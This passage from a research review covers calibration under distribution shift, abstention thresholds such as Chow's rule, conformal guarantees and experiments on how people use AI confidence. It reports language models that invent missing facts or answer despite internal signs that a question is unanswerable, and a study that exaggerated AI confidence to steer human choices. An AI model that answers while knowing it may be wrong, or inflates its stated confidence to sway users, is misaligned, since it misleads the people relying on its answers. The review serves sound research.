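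More accurate weights would not have solved the problem. On six datasets, the researchers had created the soft shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. With exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases, compared with 26% with estimated weights, and coverage was about the same. The method abstained because the effective sample was small. Even with equal weights, a 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration cases, and the yacht data had an effective sample size of only 7 under soft shift. The researchers did not test exact weights under hard shift, but where the target lies entirely outside the source range, there are no relevant calibration cases to weight.

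The two conditional shifts are more dangerous in one respect, because there is little or no sign in the inputs that the guarantee has failed. The weighted method answered 63% of the jet-engine cases and 32% of the air-quality cases, and its coverage happened to be good on both. Other methods did worse on the air-quality data. The Gaussian process covered at least 93% of held-out cases from the months before December, so testing it on those months would have given no warning that it would cover only 69% to 74% of cases in each month from December to March.

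Lawal and colleagues conclude that any guarantee beyond the source data must rely on something other than that data. An engineer can take a few labelled measurements under the new conditions, build in a physical constraint (such as concrete gaining strength with age), or leave the case to human judgement.

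## Abstaining on uncertain cases

A developer who cannot make the confidence scores correct for every case can let the model answer only when its score is high and leave the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, define it with a score and a threshold: the model gives its prediction if the score is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

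answer rate = cases answered ÷ all cases

error rate among answered cases = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the score separates likely errors from likely correct answers, the error rate too. Under hard shift, the weighted conformal method abstained on 85% of cases, leaving an answer rate of 15%.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Let c be the probability that the prediction is correct, E the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of abstaining. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − c) × E, so the model should answer when this is less than A, which means

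c > 1 − A ÷ E

Under Chow's rule, a model answers only when its probability of being right reaches a threshold set by the penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied the option of rejecting a case in work on character recognition in 1957. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 80%. If there is no penalty for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is certain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which covers checking scientific claims, sets no penalty for abstaining but avoids this result by comparing error rates at a given answer rate. In its tests, leaving out low-confidence answers reduced errors substantially at moderate answer rates, even though the six language models differed little in accuracy.

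When a person takes over the cases a model abstains on, the cost of abstaining (A) includes her mistakes. Suppose she is right on 75% of these cases, and her time on each costs 5% as much as an error (E). Then A = 0.25E + 0.05E = 0.30E, so the model should answer when its confidence is above 70%. Distribution shift can therefore change the best threshold by changing her accuracy as well as the model's.

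Abstaining below a confidence threshold requires the model's confidence to be accurate near that threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a model that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence will answer cases it should leave to a person. Recalibration can correct this overconfidence.

### Why rescaling seldom helps

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with a perfect ranking, in which every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one. If the model is right on a share a of all cases, a perfect ranking lets it answer that share without error. If it answers a larger share r, its accuracy on those cases is a ÷ r.

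The model that read 100 films was right on 67 of them, so a perfect ranking would let it answer 67 films without error. If it uses its actual scores and answers only the 50 films marked 90%, it is right on 80% of them. If it also answers the 30 films marked 80%, its accuracy falls to 72.5%, compared with 84% for a perfect ranking over the same number of films. Relabelling the three levels 80%, 60% and 45% makes the scores correct but leaves the same films in each group, so both accuracies stay the same.

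In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking. Deep ensembles, which do reorder the cases, narrowed it most. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse because it gives all the cases in a range of scores the same confidence, so the choice among them is random.

The gap grew as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, and it also appeared on tissue slides from a new hospital. To check for missing resolution, they suggest training a second model to predict where the first one errs. If the second model identifies errors better than the confidence score does, the ranking can be improved. An explanation meant to help readers find errors must also identify them better than the confidence score does.

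Heng and Soh use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to derive the best possible ranking of cases for abstention. The ideal score is an input's density among the model's correct predictions divided by its density among the wrong ones. Among all rules that withhold the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. To approximate the ratio, they compare a case's distance to training cases the model got right with its distance to those it got wrong. Their scores outperformed earlier ones under covariate shift on images and text. However, the scores are based on the model's errors on the training data, and a new kind of error may not resemble any of them.

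### When the staff cannot take the rest

Suppose a hospital chooses a threshold at which the model answers 800 of 1,000 source cases and gets 5% of those wrong. After a shift, the model answers 700 of 1,000 cases at the same threshold and gets 15% of those wrong. To get back to 5%, the hospital has to raise the threshold until the model answers only 300. That leaves 700 cases for the staff, who can take only 400.

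| Data and threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Cases for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, original threshold | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| Target, original threshold | 700 | 105 | 15% | 300 |
| Target, threshold for 5% errors | 300 | 15 | 5% | 700 |
| Target, staff fully occupied | 600 | about 83 | about 14% | 400 |

The last row assumes that the 90 additional errors are spread evenly over the 400 cases between the two target thresholds. Under that assumption, using all of the staff's time barely lowers the error rate. The hospital must accept more errors, hire more staff, let 300 patients wait or find a score with better resolution. It must first notice the problem, which is hard because the answer rate fell only from 80% to 70%. The number of wrong answers more than doubled, but the hospital cannot count them without labels.

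Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how often a threshold fails in this way. They used small language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort a customer's message by topic. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases. To set the threshold, they tested candidates on labelled cases, from the strictest to the most lenient, and stopped as soon as an upper confidence bound on the error rate exceeded 10%. Without shift, this procedure misses the target at most one time in ten.

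| Rule for answering | Shifted tests with more than 10% errors, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score, tested threshold | 3 to 5 |
| Highest probability, tested threshold | 5 to 15 |
| Conformal set with a single option | 9 to 14 |

The ranges cover different models. The learned score combined several signs of uncertainty, including how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. The researchers trained it to predict errors on source data and on two other datasets chosen to represent unknown shifts. The conformal rule did badly partly because errors were concentrated in the sets with a single option.

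Saeed and colleagues deliberately left distance from the source data out of the risk score. In some of their tests, unfamiliar cases were easy, and in others, the model gave confident wrong answers to questions that resembled the source data. They note that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so the 3 to 5 failures in their test sets are not an upper limit for other data.

### Promising an error limit and an answer rate together

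A model can meet a guarantee on errors alone by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what it takes to guarantee a minimum answer rate as well. Under covariate shift, its procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both limits, with a stated probability of being wrong, or refuses to certify one.

The two promises need different data. To check the answer rate, the developer counts how many target cases score above the threshold, which requires no labels. To check the error rate, the developer needs labelled source cases and their importance weights. Let β be the promised answer rate and s the slack, meaning the distance between β and the highest answer rate that respects the error limit. Leaving out constants, certification becomes possible when

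s ≥ (1 ÷ κ) × √(β ÷ n) + √(β ÷ m)

where n is the number of labelled source cases, m is the number of unlabelled target cases, and κ is how far the error probability of the borderline cases exceeds the limit. Halving the slack quadruples both requirements. If κ is 0.2, the labelled requirement is about 25 times the unlabelled one. In the hospital example there is no slack at all, because 5% errors allow an answer rate of 30% and the staff need the model to answer 60%. More data would not help.

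The formula holds if the developer knows the weights exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on them, such as 2, no amount of data is enough in general. In their example, the promise is an error rate of at most 50% and an answer rate of at least 50%, and some threshold meets it with 25 points of answer rate to spare. Yet for every sample size, there is a situation of this kind in which any valid procedure refuses at least half the time. This is because images or questions hardly ever repeat, so two samples do not show how much more common each input has become unless the developer can treat some inputs as alike.

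The practical version therefore divides the inputs into groups in advance, assumes all inputs in a group have the same weight, and adds a safety margin for errors in the estimated weights. The tests covered 1,024 simulated settings with at least 1,000 runs each.

| Method | Settings in which it certified a threshold | Settings with significantly too many broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
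| Estimated weights with safety margin | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |

Neither of the first two methods violated its guarantee, but the practical one almost never certified. In one setting, it needed about a million cases to certify reliably, 64 times as many as the version with exact weights. Using more groups makes the assumption about weights more plausible but requires more data. With about a million cases, the procedure always certified with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16. If the weights vary within a group and are related to the errors there, the guarantee can fail without any sign in the inputs.

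The team also tried the practical version on real questions, with Wikipedia articles as the source data and news stories as the target. To certify a model, the procedure had to guarantee at most 10% errors with at least 60% of questions answered. It refused in all 2,000 trials, 1,000 for each of two language models. Because the procedure nearly always refuses in simulations, it would probably have refused here too, so the refusals alone are weak evidence about the shift. Labelled news questions are better evidence. With errors held to 10%, Llama-3-8B could have answered at most about 5% of the questions, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. Even with 20% errors, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53%. A developer who took the estimates at face value would have certified Llama in 99.9% of trials, with an actual error rate of 28%.

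### Whether language models abstain when they should

A language model can also abstain in words, for instance by saying it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they came from, and letting them reason for longer generally made them abstain even less. They often invented the missing fact, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds internal signs that reasoning models detect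 that a problem has no solution, although they answer it anyway.

Those models are now old, but a test from October 2026 shows that the problem persists in a different form. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. When the correct option was present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing it raised the rates by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's rate rose the most, by 11 points, but it already abstained on 63% of the questions when the correct option was present. Some of those abstentions may be justified, since a model may not know the answer. Even so, abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available.

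Telling a model the costs does not reliably make it follow Chow's rule either. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an earlier test found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10% confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model, abstained too rarely. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, it abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect abstention as much as the threshold it states.

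Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers can teach it to answer or abstain on nearly everything, instead of telling problems apart. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model received 1 point for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and minus λ for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, it should answer when its probability of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so with a λ of 2.34, always answering and always abstaining would score the same on average. The trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems when the penalty was a quarter of that, and on at least 99% when it was four times as large. At the larger penalty, it abstained on every problem that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight, although under Chow's rule it should still have answered wherever it was right more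 than 90% of the time.

A developer can avoid these difficulties by applying a threshold to a separately computed confidence score, but the score must still separate right answers from wrong ones on the target data. In the study by She and colleagues, confidence did this no better than chance on specialist medical questions, so no threshold would have lowered the error rate.

### Groups with more abstentions

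Models rarely abstain at the same rate for every group. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 source patients belong to a majority group, and the model answers 90% of their cases but only 40% of the other 200. It answers 80% of cases overall, as in the hospital example, but 120 of the 200 cases that staff receive come from the minority. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data, so abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

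Raising the confidence threshold can reduce accuracy on the cases the model still answers for the group where it is already least accurate. This happens if the model's most confident predictions for that group rely on a shortcut that fails there, because the threshold then removes correct low-confidence answers and keeps wrong high-confidence ones.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds penalise small subgroups for being small, and that most attempts to balance abstentions consider only broad groups. For a small subgroup, its alternative also uses evidence from the larger groups that contain it, and it abstains only when the data rule out every consistent prediction. The paper also notes that earlier work proved that some standards of fairness cannot always be met by a classifier that cannot abstain.

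Whether more abstentions harm a group depends on what happens to the cases the model abstains on. A patient may be better off seeing a careful specialist than receiving a doubtful prediction, but may not be if they have to join a queue of 700.

### How people decide after a model abstains

Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation, combining the model's answers where it is confident with people's earlier, unaided answers everywhere else. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know a model has abstained. Two experiments tested this assumption.

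Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had abstained on all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that the prediction it would otherwise have given was right on exactly half. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with its prediction, and some with both.

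With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. Showing only the note about deferral raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people looked harder after reading it. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. On photographs the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

The photographs that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. Without seeing its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had not. This matters for systems that send unfamiliar cases to people. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) does so because people "might generalize better" than algorithms. People can have that advantage, but in this study they performed at chance on the photographs the model got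 wrong.

The second experiment involved experts and gave less encouraging results. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. A model scored each condition separately. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

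The table shows treatment decisions on the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or hidden.

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention protected patients from unneeded treatments but not from missed ones. When the model abstained, clinicians missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without a model, and about as many as when they saw wrong advice. Their overall accuracy was 55%, which was not significantly below the 62% they reached without a model. They also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained.

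Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the experienced group was small and differed in other ways. The three cases without a model always came first, so fatigue or a change in attention could explain some of the difference.

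A difference in how the two experiments withheld advice may explain the results. In the wildlife study, the model either gave advice on a photograph or did not. The clinicians received advice on some of a patient's conditions but not on others, which made the missing advice easier to misread. If a model abstains more often for one group of patients, the missed treatments could also be concentrated in that group, though neither experiment tested this.

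### What abstention leaves for explanations to do

The argument for abstention is that real people follow doubtful advice too often. Both experiments support this to the extent that people did better when wrong predictions were hidden than when they were shown. An ideal reader would do no better with abstention than with a prediction and its confidence score, because she could tell from the score whether it was below the threshold.

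When the model abstains on uncertain cases, readers no longer need explanations to help them judge doubtful advice, because there is no prediction to explain. But those are the hardest cases, and readers get no help with them. Showing similar past cases with known outcomes might help even without a prediction, but neither experiment tested this.

The other task is to catch confident errors, which abstention does not address. In the clinicians' study, the researchers could hide every wrong prediction because they knew the correct diagnoses, but in practice a threshold can't hide errors the model is confident about. In the example with the ensemble of three networks, a threshold of 80% leaves the 375 background pictures on which the members disagree to the reader, but the model still answers the other 125. The explanation's remaining benefit of 3.1 points comes entirely from those confident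 answers.

Explanations for answered cases can help only if someone reads them, which uses some of the labour that abstention was meant to save. In the hospital example, the staff have time for 100 more cases at the original threshold. Raising the threshold to send them the 100 least confident answers would catch about 22 of the 105 errors, so explanations would have to catch more than that. If the staff picked the 100 cases whose explanations looked suspicious, and found and corrected 60 errors among them, 45 errors would remain in the other 600 answers. That is an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 14% after raising the threshold. But finding those 100 cases would mean reading 700 explanations, unless the developer could automate the check. The result of an automated check could then be included in the confidence score.

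## How people use repaired uncertainty

Premise 4 of the artefact hypothesis is that people use correct confidence well. They do at least respond to warnings about shift. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) asked 192 members of the public to imagine using health apps that judged skin photographs, lung sounds and movement data. Some results came with a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the input resembled the model's training data. A high score raised participants' trust in a result and a low one reduced it. Their willingness to act on the result changed in the same direction, but less. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether participants made correct decisions. The score would also have missed a realistic shift. On another collection of skin photographs, the model's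 accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, yet the better of the two shift detectors flagged only 26% of those photographs.

### Prediction sets on corrupted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, measured accuracy directly. They recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each from ImageNet, at 25 cents per correct label. There were 1,000 possible labels, and participants could search the full list. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the other twelve had blur, snow or frost added at maximum strength. Each participant saw one of four displays:

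- no prediction
- the model's top prediction with its confidence score
- the ten most likely labels with their scores
- a conformal prediction set, with the likeliest labels first but no scores

The researchers calibrated the prediction sets on ordinary photographs, with a target coverage of 95%. They classed each photograph as easy or hard by how much probability the model gave to the correct label, and split each class by set size. The table shows participants' estimated accuracy on the corrupted photographs.

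| Corrupted photographs | No prediction | One prediction | Ten predictions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the hard photographs with smaller prediction sets, the model's top prediction was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people who had no help. The top ten predictions included the correct label for 60% of these photographs, and the prediction sets included it for 90%. People who saw the sets were nearly twice as accurate as people who had no help, but on at least 45% of these photographs the participant chose a wrong label when the correct one was in the set.

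The larger sets again had 90% coverage, but participants who saw them did no better than those who saw no prediction. A list of 91 labels can be too long to help even when it meets its coverage target. Showing the top ten labels, which included the correct one only 20% of the time, lowered accuracy by 22 points.

On the easy photographs, every display contained the correct label, and the single prediction worked best. In practice, nobody could choose the display by difficulty, because classifying a photograph as easy or hard required the correct label. The better display therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard photographs. Prediction sets beat the single prediction by about 19 points averaged over the two hard groups and lost by about 10 on the easy photographs, so they are better overall only if fewer than about two thirds of the photographs are easy. Across all the photographs participants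 labelled, including the ordinary ones, accuracy was 66% with sets, 64% with ten predictions, 63% with one and 41% with none.

The experiment compared repaired sets with confidence scores that Zhang and colleagues had not recalibrated for the corrupted photographs, so the results don't show that a set is better than a correct confidence score. They also don't show what happens when coverage fails, because the sets grew as the images deteriorated, which kept coverage at 90% on the selected hard photographs and at roughly 80% on corrupted photographs more generally. Coverage can fall much further, as it did under hard shift in the engineering benchmark.

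Failed coverage could do a lot of damage, because many people trusted the sets completely. On the corrupted photographs, 48% of the participants with prediction sets took all their answers from the sets, compared with 25% of those with ten predictions and 3% of those with one. Blur and snow made the photographs harder to recognise for people as well as for the model. A new scanner, however, might confuse the model much more than the radiologist, and then even a display that helped in this experiment could be worse than her unaided judgement.

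### Learning to correct a model's confidence

Repair would matter less if people could learn from experience how often an AI is right at each confidence level it states. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Participants learned immediately whether they had judged correctly.

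The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. In the standard version, the best rule was to believe answers with confidence above 50%. The best cut-off was about 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident one. In the reversed version, answers with low confidence were more likely to be right.

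| Version | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for over- and underconfidence almost completely, but many never learned the reversed scale. In the reversed-scale group, 44% of participants were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

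Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is her sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to her surprise, the gap between the outcome and the accuracy she expected. At the start, the typical participant treated a stated 50% as about 65%. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group, so they treated a stated 50% as about 13%.

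The experiment did not test whether this learning survives a shift, but we can calculate the effect of one from the experiment's design. With the best cut-off, an ideal observer would be right about 97% of the time. Suppose she has learned the 50% cut-off for the standard AI, and a shift then makes it overconfident. She still accepts nearly all the right answers, but now also accepts half the wrong ones, and her accuracy falls to about 75%. An unannounced repair can have the same effect as a shift. If she has adapted to an overconfident AI and the developer repairs it without telling her, she will reject about half of its right answers, and her accuracy will again fall to about 75%.

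A doctor could relearn, but probably more slowly than the participants, who received the correct answer within seconds. She may wait weeks for it or never hear. The AI's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones unusually well, with an AUC close to 1. After a shift, confidence may carry almost no such information, as She and colleagues found with specialist medical questions. A reader who relies on experience needs correct answers from the target data, just as a developer does, although she may collect them as she works.

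### When a calibrated score conflicts with the reader's own judgement

Unlike the participants in that experiment, who had no opinion of their own about the dots, a doctor reading an X-ray has to combine her own opinion with the model's prediction. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a sensible person never becomes less inclined to treat when either her own confidence or the model's confidence in the disease rises. They prove that, in some cases, a person who decides this way can't make the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence rises with the true frequency of the disease.

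In a smaller example than the one in their proof, a doctor and a model each assess 900 chest X-rays for pneumonia. For each X-ray, the doctor's suspicion is either low or high, and the model gives a 40% or 60% probability of disease.

| Doctor's suspicion | Model's probability | Films | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 400 | 20% |
| Low | 60% | 200 | 80% |
| High | 40% | 200 | 80% |
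| High | 60% | 100 | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since pneumonia appears in 240 of the 600 films it rates at 40% and 180 of the 300 it rates at 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative. Of the films with low suspicion, 40% show pneumonia, compared with 60% of those with high suspicion. The last row could arise if old scars look like pneumonia to both the doctor and the model, while real pneumonia usually shows signs that only one of them detects.

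The best rule is to treat only when exactly one of the two, the doctor's judgment or the model's prediction, points to pneumonia. This gives the right decision for 720 patients, or 80%. But a doctor who treats when one points to pneumonia is very unlikely to withhold treatment when both do. If she treats those patients too, she is right for 660 patients, or 73%. Following the model alone would give the right decision for 60%.

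Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to remedy this by calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. When the doctor's suspicion is low, the model's 40% becomes 20% and its 60% becomes 80%. When her suspicion is high, 40% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 20%. She can then just follow the score and be right 80% of the time.

This kind of repair requires more than ordinary recalibration. The doctor must record her own judgement before she sees the score, and the developer needs labelled films for every combination of her judgement and the model's score level. By the earlier formula, estimating all four rates to within 5 percentage points takes about 2,200 labelled films if the hospital labels them as they arrive, compared with about 1,100 for the model's two levels alone. A new scanner could change the model's errors, the doctor's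 or both, and the hospital would then have to collect new data and estimate the rates again.

An explanation could achieve the same result in this example. If it showed that the model was reacting to a scar, the doctor would know not to treat, and her accuracy would rise from 73% to 80%. The explanation would therefore add almost 7 points even though the score was already perfectly calibrated. An ideal reader who knew the table would need neither the explanation nor the new scores. The artefact hypothesis can hold here only if "repair" includes fitting the score to its reader.

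The 2023 paper looked for such conflicts in 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes with an AI's advice. The income task had the most severe violations of the expected order. The city task had only one clear violation and was the only task on which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. That fits the theory, but four tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence.

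*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment that deliberately varied the conflict. In it, 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Each player saw 21 of the cards, guessed, saw the AI's probability of red and could then change the guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers influenced which cards each group saw. In the group with the poorest alignment, players tended to see too few red cards when red was more likely than the AI stated, and too many when it was less likely.

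When players' first guess was the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better colour more often, by at least 15 percentage points. The groups also saw different samples of cards, so the difference may not be due to alignment alone. In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but the researchers had realigned the AI's scores using data from 302 other players. This improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The realignment only reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more thorough version might do better.

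Alignment may also make good decisions easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compare how much a learner loses over T decisions relative to the best rule. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, the loss in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

√(H × B × T)

With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of

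√(H × T × log T)

The number of AI confidence levels drops out because the learner no longer has to learn about each combination of her confidence and the AI's separately. With four levels of her own and ten of the AI's, there are 40 combinations. If the two are aligned, she needs only four cut-offs, one for each of her own levels.

The researchers ran learning algorithms on the card-game data and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that searched for cut-offs lost less than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task. It is untested whether people learn faster in the same way. The theory assumes that the correct answer always becomes known and that neither the model nor the alignment changes. If the distribution shifts, a reader could be left with four cut-offs that no longer apply.

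### When wrong scores help

If people don't combine scores with their own judgement in the best way, a developer might do better by distorting the scores to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with the same four kinds of task. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise. They changed their response only about half the time, although the advice was more accurate than they were. (The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.)

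The researchers fitted a model of how people react to advice and used it to find the distortion of the AI's stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The result was an exaggeration that made even the AI's weakest advice look fairly certain. In experiments with new participants, the exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who tried only two tasks, accuracy was higher than with undistorted scores by 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 points on the cities.

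Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and she adopts its answer on a random half of the cases. She is then right 80% of the time. If exaggerated confidence makes her adopt its answer on 60% of the cases, her accuracy rises to 82%. After a shift that lowers the AI's accuracy to 60%, the same exaggeration reduces her accuracy from 65% to 64%.

In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the benefit of exaggerating a model's confidence also depended on the model's accuracy. Exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 points at 75%. If the trend continued, the benefit would disappear at an accuracy of about 72% or 73%. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy and makes a model overconfident, so exaggerating its confidence further is likely to backfire on target data.

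The effect might not last on source data either. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover the exaggeration, whereas participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. The paper acknowledges that its method can mislead users and describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) found a benefit from the opposite distortion. The study asked 300 novices to state the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 cells with the correct answers, then judged another 100 and saw the output of a 94% accurate network after each judgment. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the third saw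 only its answers. All three groups then took a test without the network.

At first, the novices were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their stated probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. Only those who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The recalibrated network was right 94% of the time, so its probabilities were usually close to certainty and gave overconfident novices no example of caution.

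Accuracy improved by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. People seem to have learned from the cautious display to be less certain in general, but not which cells were difficult. Because they took the test without the network, the study does not show that a cautious display leads to better joint decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues' results suggest that it may lead people to ignore good advice.

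The paper also cites earlier evidence that people's confidence in themselves drifts toward the confidence of an AI they work with. If that happens under shift, an overconfident model would show the doctor an inflated score and make her too sure of her own reading, which she has to weigh against the model's when deciding whether to overrule it.

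## Human knowledge that no confidence score contains

A doctor weighing a model's prediction against her own judgement may know things missing from the model's data, such as a recent change in how her hospital keeps records. Premise 5 of the artefact hypothesis, that an explanation adds nothing useful to a correct confidence score, is most doubtful when she has such knowledge.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict a disease from patients' records. One field is a referral code, which used to mean that another doctor suspected the disease. The code now marks routine checks, but it still appears on 400 of every 1,000 records. The model still treats the code as a sign of disease, so its accuracy on those 400 cases falls from 90% to 50%, while its accuracy on the other 600 stays at 90%. It displays 90% confidence for every patient. Staff working without the model are right in 75% of cases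 in each group.

Staff who believe the 90% follow the model and are right on 200 + 540 = 740 cases, or 74%, slightly worse than they do without the model. Now suppose each of the 400 predictions comes with the explanation "this prediction rests on the code". Staff who know that the code has changed can use their own judgement on those cases and follow the model on the rest. They are right on 300 + 540 = 840 cases, or 84%.

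### Two worlds with the same data

The developer has labelled records from before the change and unlabelled records from after it. These are not enough to repair the score, because they could look the same at a clinic where the code had kept its old meaning.

| | Code keeps its meaning | Code now marks routine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source records | Same | Same |
| Unlabelled target records | Same | Same |
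| Correct confidence with the code | 90% | 50% |
| Correct confidence without the code | 90% | 90% |
| Score from any label-free method, with the code | c | c |

A method that uses only the first two rows receives identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same score, c. An ensemble's members disagree equally often in both, and every importance weight is 1. The score is off by 90% − c in one world and by c − 50% in the other. These errors add up to 40 points, so at least one is 20 points or more.

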